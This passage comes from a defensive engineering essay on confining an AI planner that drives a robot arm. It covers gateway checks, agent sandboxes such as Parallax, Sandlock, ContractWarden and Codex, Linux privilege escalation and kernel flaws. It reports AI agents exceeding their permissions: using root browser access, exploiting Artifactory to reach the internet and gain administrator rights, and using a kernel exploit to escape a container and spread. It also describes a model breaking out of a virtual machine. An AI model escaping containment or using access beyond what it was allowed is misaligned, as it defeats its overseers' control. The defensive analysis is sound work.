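    if (!read_state(arm) || arm->moving || arm->stop_pressed ||
        !path_is_clear(arm, r.joint, r.target))
        return reject(client, "state");

    /* Record the decision, then act */
    if (!log_allowed(&r))
        return reject(client, "log");

    return send_move(arm, r.joint, r.target, r.speed, lim->current);
}
```

Suppose joint 2 is at 10 degrees, and the planner requests a move to 45 degrees at 30 degrees per second. Joint 2 may move between -90 and 90 degrees at up to 40 degrees per second.

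1. The planner writes a 16-byte message to its socket, with 45000 as the target and 30000 as the speed.
2. The kernel copies the message into the gateway's memory. The socket is of the SOCK_SEQPACKET type, which keeps messages separate, and the MSG_TRUNC flag makes recv return the true length of a message that is too long.
3. The gateway finds that the format is correct and that both numbers are within the limits.
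4. It reads the joint angles, the stop button and the scanner, and calculates where the gripper will pass. This step is necessary because each joint can be within its own range while the combination drives the gripper into the table.
5. It logs the request and its decision.
6. It releases the brake through can0 and sends the movement through the serial port.

The movement takes a little over a second, and the gateway then sets the brake again. The planner has no message that controls the brake, so it cannot release the brake at any other time.

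If the planner requests the same target at 300 degrees per second, the gateway rejects the request at step 3. The planner also cannot set the force, because send_move builds the command from checked values and adds a fixed limit on the motor's current.

If the gateway refuses to act when the log fails, a full disk stops the arm. That is usually the right outcome, but a planner could deliberately fill the disk by sending many bad requests, so the gateway should limit how many requests it accepts per second. Stopping the arm should always be possible, even when the log has failed or the limit has been reached.

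These checks do not ensure that the planner chooses well. An attacker who has compromised the planner can still order any permitted movement, such as emptying a cup that the gripper is holding. If that matters, someone has to write a rule against it that the gateway can check.

### An agent that can only propose

Fokou's Parallax, published in April 2026, applies the same division to agents that work with files, shells and networks. A sandboxed agent process runs the language model and proposes actions, such as running a command. A separate process, the engine, checks each proposal with a component called Shield and carries out those that pass. OpenParallax is the open-source implementation.

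Shield has to judge far more varied requests than the arm's gateway, and it does so in up to four stages:

1. Written rules allow or deny an action by its type and path, or send it to a later stage.
2. A pattern matcher with 37 rules and a small text classifier examine the action, and either can block it.
3. A separate language model judges doubtful cases. It receives the action and its contents but none of the agent's conversation, and by default Shield can consult it only 100 times a day.
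4. The user decides. If nobody answers within five minutes, Shield refuses.

An error at any stage blocks the action.

Fokou tested Shield with 280 harmful tool calls, which are structured requests an agent makes to carry out an action, and 50 legitimate actions. The default configuration blocked 277 of the harmful calls (98.9 per cent) and none of the legitimate actions. The strictest setting, which applies the classifier to every type of action, blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 legitimate actions (36 per cent). The three harmful calls that the default configuration allowed were the deletion of a temporary file, an upload to a plausible web address and a command that prints environment variables.

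These results measure only the validator. The test program bypassed the language model and sent each tool call directly to Shield, as a compromised agent might. The tests did not involve the agent process, which is what the sandbox confines. The results are therefore relevant to premise 4, but they are not evidence that the agent cannot reach a file or a network without going through the engine.

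Fokou had a good reason for testing in this way. In preliminary runs, three language models refused every harmful task, so those runs provided no evidence about Shield. But the percentages probably overstate Shield's effectiveness. The original rules missed several kinds of file, and Fokou added rules and 17 attack patterns after testing exposed such gaps. The final score is for this adjusted policy, so new attacks might succeed more often. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because with only 50 trials the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

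The engine itself is a larger concern. OpenParallax's documentation describes it as "privileged, unsandboxed", and Fokou's paper says that it has full access to the host. If Shield wrongly allows a request, the engine therefore carries it out with that access. Fokou acknowledges that Shield checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, so an agent could ask the engine to write a script and then run it. If Shield allows both requests, the engine becomes a confused deputy, running the agent's script with access to the whole machine.

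OpenParallax reduces the damage by saving a copy of a file before changing or deleting it. A user can restore the file later but cannot recall data that the script has sent elsewhere. This protection helps even less with a robot, because moving the arm back to its earlier position does not undo a collision.

The agent's confinement is also looser in practice than in the paper. Fokou writes that the agent has no access to the file system, but the OpenParallax documentation lets it read files in the user's workspace and connect to its model provider. On Linux, OpenParallax confines the agent with Landlock, whose network rules restrict connections by port, not by host. A rule that lets the agent reach its provider on port 443 would also let it reach any other server on that port. If the machine has no supported sandbox, the agent still starts, with a warning.

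Most of Shield would be too slow for the arm. Its written rules take less than a millisecond, but the classifier took a median of 1.9 seconds to decide and the language model 2.1 seconds. Fokou attributes much of the classifier's delay to the way his program loads it, and expects to reduce that delay. He also notes that many robots need a response within 10 milliseconds, which rules out a call to a remote model. The arm's gateway needs neither the classifier nor the language model, because its limits are numbers.

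### Confining each command

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) instead lets an agent's commands run, each in its own sandbox. It needs no administrator rights because it uses Landlock and seccomp, and it is meant for developers' computers, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute.

Sandlock chooses how to enforce each rule based on when the necessary information is available. A list of readable directories stays the same throughout a run, so Landlock can enforce it in the kernel. The address a program will connect to is not known until the program makes the call, so Sandlock uses seccomp's user notification and a supervisor to check it. If neither the kernel rules nor the supervisor can apply a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the operation.

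A connection shows how the supervisor works. Suppose a command may contact one package server:

1. Before the command starts, Sandlock looks up the server's name and keeps the resulting address, so a later change to the name has no effect.
2. The command calls connect, and the kernel suspends the call.
3. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory and compares the copy with the permitted one.
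4. If they match, the supervisor duplicates the command's socket and makes the connection from its own copy of the address, which avoids the race that comes from letting the original call continue.

Sandlock can also restrict web requests by method, host and path, but for encrypted traffic the command first has to trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read it.

The developer can add a function that examines each program's arguments when the program starts. For example, if the arguments show that an installation has finished and the tests are starting, the function can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. The kernel rules and the supervisor then enforce that decision. Wang and Zheng treat the function's result only as a signal, because hostile code can rename a program or replace it with its own version.

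Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time needed to start a command. Running the small program echo took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and 44 times as long in Docker. The Redis database ran at nearly its normal speed. Sending network messages through the supervisor raised the round-trip time from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time taken by a call to a remote language model.

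The evidence that Sandlock confines programs is weaker than the evidence about its speed. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories, and all ten gave the intended result. These checks show that the rules work in simple cases, but none was a sustained attempt to defeat the supervisor. Confinement depends on the supervisor, the kernel and the agent program that sets the rules all working correctly.

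On the robot's computer, Sandlock would suit an executor such as a shell but not the arm, because a confined process with permission to write to the serial port can still send any speed. Commands in the sandbox should also run under an account that cannot connect to the gateway's socket, because Sandlock accepts Landlock version 6, which has no rules for Unix sockets with a path.

### Limits that a person approves before the task

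For each task in ContractWarden (September 2026), the user first declares the files that matter. A language model may suggest "allow", "deny" or "no_egress" for each file; "no_egress" permits reading but then blocks network access. A person confirms every choice before the task starts, and the complete list becomes the contract for that task.

The order of the start-up prevents untrusted code from running before its restrictions are in place:

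1. A launcher creates a process that waits and does not yet run the task.
2. The launcher sends the contract and the process's pidfd to a privileged service.
3. The service checks who sent the message, installs the rules in the kernel and reads them back.
4. If everything matches, the launcher lets the process continue. Otherwise the task never starts.

The rules run as BPF programs on the kernel's security hooks, as in the BPF LSM example for the arm's port. They also track data passed between processes. Suppose a process reads a customer list marked no_egress and copies part of it to a temporary file. If a second process reads that file, it loses network access too. The same happens when the data passes through a pipe or Unix socket. ContractWarden checks each send as well as each new connection, because a process might connect before it reads the list.

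Cui and colleagues tested 19 properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. The repetitions make chance failures and timing problems less likely, but they cover only 19 different tests, which the team derived from its own list of threats. One of the 19 confirms that a rule for a directory stops applying 32 levels below it, which is a limit of the system.

On three file-access workloads, ContractWarden added 12 to 13 per cent to the running time in a virtual machine and 36 to 62 per cent on physical hardware. The ContractWarden paper attributes the difference to the physical machine finishing the underlying work faster, which makes the checks a larger share of the total. The workloads did almost nothing except open and read files. In a separate measurement of a million such operations, the checks added about a quarter of a microsecond each, which would not noticeably slow most agents.

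The guarantee covers only files that the user declares and routes that the authors implemented. It excludes some kinds of device, some ways for processes to communicate, and a compromised kernel. The network checks cover TCP and UDP, so no_egress may not stop a serial command or a frame to the brake. The person may also approve the wrong contract, and the authors have not yet studied how well people make these choices.

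The arm's gateway could still use the same procedure. Before a task, an operator could approve a smaller working area and a lower top speed, and the gateway could load those limits before it accepts the planner's first request. The planner might suggest the limits, but the operator's approval should reach the gateway by a route the planner cannot use.

### Withholding execution or confining it

According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, OpenAI's terminal coding agent, Codex CLI, runs every shell command in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask before it acts. By default, commands have no network access and can usually change only files in the current workspace.

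On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, which gives a program its own view of the file system, together with no_new_privs and a seccomp filter for network calls. The Codex repository's page *linux sandbox* lists Landlock as an older alternative.

The two approaches fail in different cases:

| Case | A gateway that checks the request | A sandbox around the command |
|---|---|---|
| `make test` runs a build file that also uploads the source code | The request does not mention the upload, so the gateway may allow it | The upload fails because the command has no network access |
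| The agent deletes the project's source files | A rule can refuse the deletion | The deletion succeeds because the files are in the workspace |
| The agent overwrites a colleague's work on a permitted server | A rule can refuse the operation | The connection is permitted, so the operation may succeed |
| The planner asks for a dangerous speed | The gateway refuses | A process that may use the port can send any speed |

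Checking requests works well when a request describes its whole effect, as a request to move one joint does. It works badly for a shell command, which can start a program that does almost anything. A sandbox applies to everything the program does, including actions nobody foresaw, but it cannot distinguish good from bad uses of a permitted file or connection.

Fokou objects that most sandboxes for agents confine model-generated code but leave the model's own process able to act. The criticism is fair when that process keeps the user's full rights. Some part of Codex has to remain outside the sandbox because it starts the commands and can relax the rules. However, a system can confine both the generated code and the model's process. Wang and Zheng let an agent program restrict itself with Landlock after start-up, and also suggest that a server offering tools to agents confine each tool separately.

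Combining the approaches would correct the main weakness of Parallax. After the engine approves a command, it could start the command in a sandbox that permits only what the request needs. If the validator misjudged a script, the script still could not access the user's keys or the network. The sandbox would add only about 5 milliseconds per command.

A second gateway on the robot's computer should run the shell commands, because the arm's gateway does not need to start programs. The list of routes to each executor must then include both gateways, and the shell gateway must have no access to the arm.

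Approvals can weaken either design. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that when the sandbox blocks a command, Codex recognises the refusal from the command's exit code and error output, asks for approval, relaxes the policy and tries again. The command produces that output itself, so an error message does not prove that the sandbox blocked anything, and the user should judge the request on its merits. Users who face many such requests may stop reading them. Errico cites research in which reviewers with many requests to review approved actions as a matter of routine.

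According to OpenAI, Codex can send eligible approval requests to a reviewing agent instead of the user. This avoids tiring the user, but the decision depends on another model that may read text from an attacker. Users can turn off the sandbox and the approval requests, which makes the sandbox a discretionary control. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company removes this choice for its own staff. A requirements file permits only the read-only and workspace modes, and a managed network policy requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A robot controller needs the same arrangement, with the file under an administrator's account.

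### A connection or an email

One objection to kernel enforcement is that the kernel works at the wrong level. When an agent sends an email, the kernel receives calls to open a connection and write bytes to it. Errico makes this argument in detail in AARM, a specification for systems that control what agents do, which compares several places to put the checks, including a gateway and the kernel. Errico rates the kernel as the hardest to bypass, but notes that it has no record of the user's request and cannot read encrypted messages. A system that relies on the kernel alone therefore cannot meet the specification. Errico recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop that blocks known dangers, such as connections to a malicious address.

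The argument is correct about a kernel that has to judge an email by itself, but a gateway changes what the kernel has to decide. Suppose only the gateway can connect to the mail server, and only the gateway holds the password. The planner sends it a request with a recipient, a subject and a text. The gateway composes and sends the email itself, so it does not have to work out from network traffic that this is an email, and it can check the recipient against a list before anything is encrypted. The kernel only has to decide which process may connect to the mail server, and it has the information to do that.

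Errico lists direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands among the actions that a gateway does not cover, because an agent can perform them without going through it. Gateways therefore need the kernel, where network namespaces, seccomp filters and SELinux rules can close those routes. Errico says the gateway is hard to bypass only if the network sends all the agent's traffic through it, which is a version of the sole-pathway claim.

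He also underestimates the kernel when he writes that, without help from the application, it cannot determine whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files. Cui and colleagues built a system that does this for declared files by recording which processes have read them. The rule is blunt, because a process that has read the customer list loses network access even for sending unrelated data. But the rule doesn't depend on the content of the message, so it also works when the message is encrypted.

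Some decisions are difficult even for a gateway. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to email a business partner, but not to send those records to that partner. Errico proposes keeping a history of the session and comparing each action with the user's original request. If the history is not enough to decide, the system should postpone the action and obtain more information or ask a person. His specification also forbids any mode that lets actions proceed unchecked when the checking system fails.

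To make this comparison, the gateway needs the user's original request, which Errico suggests supplying at the start of the session. The request should come directly from the program in which the user typed it, because a compromised planner could invent one to justify its actions. Even then, the gateway will sometimes misinterpret the request because it is written in ordinary language. AARM specifies what such a system should do, but Errico reports no tests of how often one would make the correct decision.

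A gateway can check commands to a robot arm more easily than it can check outgoing email. A short program can compare measurements with limits to determine whether a movement is too fast, too far or too close to a person. Deciding whether an email should go out requires understanding what it says and why someone wants to send it, so an email gateway is likely to need a person's approval for the most important cases.

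## Privilege escalation and the shared kernel

Premise 5 of the sole-pathway claim is that no confined process can alter the kernel or the policy. It fails if somebody gives the planner a powerful right by mistake. It can also fail if the planner takes over the gateway through a flaw in the gateway's code, or exploits a flaw in the kernel. Careful configuration can prevent mistaken grants and limit what an intruder gains from the gateway, but it can only reduce exposure to kernel flaws.

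### Rights granted by mistake

A planner that runs as root is the obvious mistake. Single capabilities are easier to overlook. Linux has about 40 of them, and these are some that the planner should never hold:

| Capability | What it would let the planner do |
|---|---|
| CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | Open the arm's port regardless of its mode bits |
| CAP_FOWNER, CAP_CHOWN | Change the port's mode bits or its owner |
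| CAP_SETUID | Switch to the gateway's account |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE | Read and change the gateway's memory |
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | Load code into the kernel |
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Mount file systems, join other namespaces and much else |

A program file can carry capabilities, which a process receives when it starts the program. Suppose a developer attaches CAP_NET_ADMIN to the file python3 so that a Python script can bring up can0. Every Python program on the machine then gets that capability, including the planner.

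A flaw in a set-user-ID program such as sudo can also give the planner root's rights.

Some permissions give root access without appearing to. Members of the docker group can ask the Docker service, which normally runs as root, to start a container with access to the host's devices, so membership effectively gives them root access. If root runs a start-up script from a technician's home directory at boot, a planner running under the technician's account can also gain root access by editing the script and waiting for the next restart.

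A model can find such a grant without being hostile. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp. The agent's interface had no way to set the timestamp. While looking for one, the agent discovered that its browser had root privileges and used them to make the change.

### What each restriction prevents

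For the planner's service, systemd can apply several restrictions at once:

```
[Service]
User=planner
NoNewPrivileges=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=
RestrictNamespaces=yes
```

NoNewPrivileges= sets the no_new_privs flag, which seccomp filters also require, so neither sudo nor the altered python3 can give the planner extra rights. The flag does not affect rights the planner already holds. It also does not affect the Docker service or the start-up script, because in both cases a process that is already privileged carries out the action.

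The empty CapabilityBoundingSet= removes every capability from the planner and prevents it from regaining one by starting a program. The planner can still do whatever its account and groups allow, so the setting does not replace the mode bits on the arm's port.

User namespaces partly undo this protection, because a process can gain capabilities inside one that are missing from its bounding set. These capabilities apply only to things the namespace owns, such as its network interfaces, so the process cannot use them to open the arm's port, but it can use them to reach more kernel code. RestrictNamespaces=yes prevents the planner from creating namespaces. Setting user.max_user_namespaces to 0 prevents every process on the machine from creating user namespaces, which also stops many browser sandboxes and containers that run without root. If the robot's computer needs those, the administrator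 should restrict only the planner and other untrusted services.

Root can load a kernel module, and so change any rule, unless something prevents it. Linux's lockdown feature, in its "integrity" mode, blocks unsigned modules, unsigned replacement kernels, and writes to kernel memory through /dev/mem. It doesn't protect devices, so a root process can still open the serial port unless SELinux or the device controller blocks it.

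Lockdown does not block a signed module that has a flaw. Linux often loads modules automatically when a program requests a feature, such as an unusual type of socket, so even an unprivileged process can cause a vulnerable module to load. Setting kernel.modules_disabled to 1 prevents any more modules from loading until the next restart. The administrator should set it last, after the drivers for the arm's adapter and the CAN bus have loaded. If a technician later replaces the adapter with a model that needs a different driver, the new adapter will not work until the machine restarts.

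### When the gateway has the flaw

A flaw in the gateway breaks premise 4, that no request can lead the gateway to issue a forbidden command. It also breaks premise 5 if the gateway has rights over the policy. Like the planner, the gateway should therefore run under its own account with an empty capability set. Developers sometimes run programs like this as root to get real-time scheduling, but systemd can set the scheduling before it starts the gateway.

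The July incident shows that restrictions can fail through a single permitted service. OpenAI's test environment gave agents no direct internet access but let them install software through Artifactory, a package server. In May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and in June they exploited another to become its administrators. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents began exploiting a further flaw on 8 July.

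Artifactory is a large program that handles many package formats, and its developers did not write it to confine hostile agents. The arm's gateway accepts only one 16-byte message, so it has far less code that could contain a mistake.

Kernel rules can still contain a service after an intruder finds a flaw in it. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test in which the company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The model found that it could make the host's printing service overwrite files as root, but AppArmor denied the service access to the paths the model needed. Kernel rules must let the arm's gateway use the serial port, so only limits outside the gateway can restrain an intruder who takes it over.

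### One kernel holds every rule

The kernel's record of each process contains, or points to, the process's account, capabilities, security label, namespaces, Landlock layers, seccomp filters and open files. If a flaw lets the planner write to kernel memory, the planner may be able to change these entries. If the planner can run its own code in the kernel, it can also call the serial driver directly, without going through any of the access checks.

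One kernel mechanism can make up for a configuration mistake in another. But adding more mechanisms does little against an intruder who already controls the kernel, because they all depend on it and fail together.

Some kernel flaws are less serious than this. They may only crash the machine or reveal a little memory, or they may give a process root's account but leave the rest of its record unchanged, so that SELinux can still restrict it. An administrator cannot know in advance which kind the planner will find.

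Sandlock and ContractWarden, the two systems that restrict agents through Linux's own mechanisms, both assume that the kernel is sound. Developers have long had to assume this, and until recently an attacker needed rare skills to compromise the kernel. The events of 2026 make the assumption much harder to defend.

### Kernel flaws in 2026

Four kernel flaws received wide attention in the spring. According to Techzine's *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities*, attackers had already exploited two of them, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. All four require an attacker to already have some access to the machine. The planner has this access because it runs on the robot's computer, so the requirement doesn't reduce the risk as it would on a server that runs only trusted programs.

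On 19 July, OpenAI's agents exploited a recently published kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, on the company's own systems. They identified the host machine's kernel version, obtained an existing exploit for the flaw, and adapted it. They used it to escape an Artifactory container and gain root on the host, then moved to other connected systems. The container and the host shared a kernel, as the planner and the gateway do.

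The US cybersecurity agency CISA later added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and recommended patching it by 30 August. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* found no other reports of anyone exploiting it.

Four days after the agents used the flaw, Alsawaf (2026) published a much less alarming assessment in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, using Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 kernel vulnerabilities published since 1 July. Cheaper models dismissed the clearly minor ones, and a stronger model analysed the rest and then tried to refute its own findings. Of the nine that remained, four were serious but affected only particular configurations, such as an old network card in an unusual mode, and five needed a specific service or build option. None appeared to be an industry-wide emergency.

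Kernel developers assign vulnerability numbers very freely, which is evidence against treating every published flaw as a crisis. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports 5,976 for the year so far, but that count is a poor guide to how many an attacker could use.

But the triage dismissed CVE-2026-53362 and CVE-2026-53359 because the kernel's developers had already fixed them. OpenAI's agents had just used the first flaw, and GPT-5.6-Cyber later built an exploit for the second in the Trail of Bits test, though the attempt only froze the host. A fix in the kernel's source does not protect a machine until it is installed there, which matters for robots because their owners may update them only during planned maintenance.

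OpenAI's research, reported in November, concerned the latest kernel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the company ran an unreleased model in mid-October against machines with a standard desktop distribution:

1. Agents selected the security-relevant code that low-privileged users can reach, about 7 per cent of the kernel.
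2. Other agents searched it and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A further group reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines.
4. Agents then developed 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user root. After grouping those with the same cause, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws.

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each distinct flaw. In July, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI*, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The price fell by more than half in three months, though the two runs may have differed in more than the model.

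These figures come from OpenAI and concern its own product, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* remarks that the announcement reads partly like marketing. Agents' claims of success also need checking. In an earlier run, agents claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one assigned. Those 20 still reached root, and OpenAI says its researchers review every exploit before reporting the flaw. By the end of the ten-day project, kernel developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main source, and fixes for another 43 were waiting.

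The triage and the OpenAI research are compatible because Alsawaf asked which published flaws a typical company should patch at once, while OpenAI asked how many ways an ordinary user has to become root. OpenAI's question is much closer to the one about the planner. Its researchers concluded that a well-resourced attacker with a low-privileged account on an unpatched system should count as having root.

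Premise 5 therefore requires installing updates promptly, but updates cannot help with flaws that have no fix. Anthropic wrote that over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities its Mythos Preview model had found, in all kinds of software, were still unpatched.

### Keeping vulnerable code out of reach

A flaw is harmless to the robot if the planner cannot make the kernel run the faulty code, and the planner's short seccomp filter blocks most of the system calls that could do so. One of the spring's flaws, ssh-keysign-pwn, depends on pidfd_getfd, which the filter blocks. CVE-2026-53362 is in the IPv6 networking code, and the filter blocks socket creation, so the planner probably could not have reached that flaw either. The agents at OpenAI needed a shell, package tools and network access, so such a strict filter would be impractical for them.

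A filtered process can always reach some kernel code. In 2014, researchers found a flaw in futex, a call that threads use to wait for one another, that let ordinary programs gain root. Almost every filter has to allow futex, including the planner's, which must also allow calls for memory management and Unix sockets. Alsawaf's list includes a flaw in the Unix socket code that was judged impossible to exploit during the triage.

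Capabilities, namespaces and device permissions also decide which code a process can reach. Several of the July flaws depend on one of them:

| Flaw in | What a process needs to reach it | Setting that withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| A mode of the IPsec network protocol | CAP_NET_ADMIN, which a new user namespace can supply | RestrictNamespaces= |
| Support for encrypted virtual machines on AMD processors | Access to /dev/kvm | Private /dev, device controller |
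| The driver for computing on AMD graphics processors | Access to the graphics processor | Private /dev, device controller |

The triage set aside the graphics flaw partly because it requires local access to that hardware. An inference service that runs the robot's model on an AMD GPU has that access. The robot's administrator should check each flaw against the robot's devices and services rather than rely on a general ranking.

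New kernel versions can also widen access to old code. Cybernews describes a flaw in SMC-D, a networking feature that used to run only on IBM mainframes, where few people had examined it. A later kernel made it available on ordinary computers. A process needed CAP_NET_ADMIN to exploit the flaw. A robot has no use for SMC-D, so its kernel can be built without it, which removes the flaw whatever capabilities its processes hold.

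Measurements of the benefit are rough. OpenAI also tested its system on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a hardened kernel with fewer features exposed, where it produced 21 privilege escalation exploits in 112 hours for $32,936. That is about $1,570 each, roughly a fifth more than on the desktop system, which suggests that hardening had a modest effect on the price of an exploit. But the run cost less than 3 per cent as much as the main one and may have found only the easiest flaws, so the comparison probably understates the benefit. The comparison also covers a whole set of defences, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a filter as strict as the planner's.

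The Trail of Bits test is a smaller but clearer example. One flaw the model found was in the code for the virtual machine's display, but the model could not use it because the machine had no display attached.

### What must fail before the arm moves

A seccomp filter limits the system calls the planner can make to the kernel that protects the arm. Stronger separation places another kernel between the planner and that kernel, or moves the arm to a separate machine. These options differ in what has to fail before the planner can move the arm without the gateway's approval.

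| Separation | What must fail | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel with a strict filter | Kernel code the planner can still reach | Maintaining the rules |
| User-space kernel | The user-space kernel, then the host kernel | Slower system calls, missing features |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine software, or the host kernel code that serves it | Memory, a second kernel to update, difficult GPU access |
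| Separate computer for the executors | The software that receives messages on that computer | More hardware, a slower link, separate administration |
| Hardware interlock | The interlock as well as the software | Wiring, inspections, unwanted stops |

A gateway that accepts a bad request defeats every option except the interlock.

### A kernel in user space

gVisor is a program that does much of a kernel's work as an ordinary process. Google released it in 2018, according to its developers' description quoted by the blogger pncnmnp, who also found strong signs that ChatGPT runs code in it. When the planner opens a file or creates a socket, gVisor handles the call with its own code. It makes only a limited set of calls to the host kernel, under a seccomp filter of its own.

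To reach the arm's port, the planner would have to take over gVisor and then find a host kernel flaw that gVisor's permitted calls can trigger. The planner still needs to connect to the gateway, but gVisor blocks the host's Unix sockets unless the administrator allows them. The kernel may then identify the connection to the gateway by the sandbox's account instead of the planner's, so the sandbox should have an account that nothing else uses.

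ClawLess adds a policy checker to this design. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, describe each rule as a set of permissions P that a component has for an object. For the robot, a rule could state that P(arm, Agent) is empty. Another rule applies to every object e:

```
P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)
```

A script that the agent downloads runs in the sandbox, so it can never have more permissions than the agent. The agent can never have more permissions than the monitor that supervises it. An automatic solver checks a configuration against such rules before the agent starts, much as SELinux's compiler checks neverallow rules. BPF programs then check the agent's system calls. Rules can also depend on earlier events, as ContractWarden's no_egress rule does.

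The proof covers the policy, not the software that enforces it. Lu and colleagues assume that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, but acknowledge that no software or hardware is free of them. To support their choice of a user-space kernel, they count the vulnerabilities published over ten years and find 37 for Docker and one for user-space kernels. The comparison is weak because gVisor is less than ten years old and the Docker figure appears to count flaws in Docker's own software, not in the Linux kernel underneath. The argument that gVisor exposes less of the host kernel is more convincing.

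gVisor makes system calls slower, which hardly affects a planner that mostly computes. Compatibility is a bigger cost, since some programs need features that gVisor lacks. It supports only some graphics processors, and for those it forwards commands to the host's driver, so flaws in that driver may stay within reach.

### A small virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware separates the machine from the host. If the planner gains root there, it controls only the guest. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents twice gained root in the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but network controls outside the machine stopped it until it found a way through Artifactory.

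General-purpose virtual machines have many features, and any of them could provide a way to escape. GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from one that Trail of Bits set up, even after the tester updated its software to the latest versions. MicroVMs such as Amazon's Firecracker leave out most of those features. The model failed to escape from Firecracker, but it froze the host by exploiting kernel flaws.

On the robot, a freeze would also stop the gateway, perhaps in the middle of a movement, so the arm's own controller needs a reliable timeout.

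iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Paulos Yibelo broke out of Firecracker in October, gaining root on the host through a flaw in the host kernel's networking code. Firecracker itself was not at fault, and updating the guest did not help. Operators had to patch the host kernel and restart. Yibelo ran Firecracker as root without its jailer, a launcher that confines the Firecracker process with namespaces and a seccomp filter. Amazon said its own services were not affected.

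The flaw was in the code that handles network packets from a guest. The planner does not need a network card, because Firecracker can connect the guest to a Unix socket on the host, which is enough for requests to the gateway. The administrator should use the jailer, attach as few virtual devices as possible, and keep the guest and host kernels up to date.

A microVM also needs memory for its own kernel and a processor that supports virtualisation. Firecracker does not give guests direct access to a graphics processor, so a planner that runs a large model would need a separate inference service or different virtual machine software. After the July incident, OpenAI required microVMs for all workloads in the affected environment.

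### A second computer for the arm

Moving the gateway to its own small computer removes the shared kernel. The arm's USB adapter, the CAN adapter and the enable pin connect to that computer, and a single cable links it to the planner's machine. An intruder with full control of the planner's kernel can then only send messages over the cable. To do more, the intruder needs a flaw in the gateway or in the code that receives messages for it.

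The type of cable affects how much of the second computer's code is exposed. A network connection exposes its network software, and USB exposes many drivers. A plain serial line exposes very little, but it is slow. At 115,200 bits per second, the gateway's 16-byte request takes about 1.4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for single movements, but a 96,000-byte list of 1,000 points would take more than eight seconds. A planner that sends long lists therefore needs a network link with a firewall that allows only the gateway's port.

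The gateway also loses the kernel's record of which process sent a request, so it has to treat everything on the cable as coming from the planner. An operator's approval of new limits must therefore arrive some other way, such as through a panel attached to the second computer.

Both computers need updates and administrators, and a shared login can undo the separation between them. If the planner's machine stores a key that opens the gateway's machine, an attacker with root on the planner's machine can soon get root on the gateway's. Running the gateway on a microcontroller with no general-purpose operating system avoids remote logins and comes closer to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. However, the developer then has to rewrite the gateway for the microcontroller, and checks that use a laser scanner or a model of the room may not fit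 on it.

A second computer seems worth its cost for a robot that can injure someone. A small board is cheap compared with an industrial arm, and using one means the design no longer depends on the planner's kernel being sound.

### A circuit that cuts the power

A hardware interlock disconnects the motors when a sensor or switch detects a dangerous condition, such as an open gate, a pressed stop button or a joint at the end of its range. It works even if an intruder controls the planner, the gateway and both kernels, because no message from them can reconnect the motors.

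The interlock must also cover the brake. If it cuts the motors' power but leaves the brake under the control of the CAN bus, a frame could release the brake and let the arm fall. A spring-loaded brake that needs current to release prevents this if that current passes through the same interlock, because cutting the power then sets the brake.

An interlock can enforce only what its sensors measure. It can stop the arm when somebody opens the gate, but it cannot detect that the arm is about to empty a cup over a keyboard. Programmable safety controllers can also monitor speed and position, but they need protection too. If anyone can change their limits over the network, the planner may have another route to the arm. Requiring a key switch or a physical connection for changes prevents this.

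The interlock needs inspections and sometimes causes stops that turn out to be unnecessary. Frequent stops tempt operators to bypass it, so the designer should place sensors where ordinary work does not trigger them.

For software executors, which have no motor circuit to cut, the closest equivalent is a limit enforced by a system that neither the planner nor the gateway can administer. Examples are a bank's daily payment limit and a backup server's rule that allows new copies but blocks the deletion of old ones.

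## Checking that the restrictions are in force

A rule can be correct in its configuration file and still have no effect on the machine. The kernel may lack a feature the rule needs, or the planner may still be running under old settings. These failures are easy to miss because a planner with too many permissions works normally. An operator therefore has to check the running machine as well as the configuration files.

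### When a sandbox library skips a restriction

OpenParallax restricts its agent process with Landlock through a library for the Go language. The library's page on pkg.go.dev defines four modes, which differ in when the library reports an error:

| Mode | Not running on Linux | Linux without Landlock | Landlock is available, but applying it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Error | Error | Error |
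| OnlySupported | Continues | Error | Error |
| OnlyAvailable | Continues | Continues | Error |
| Try | Continues | Continues | Continues |

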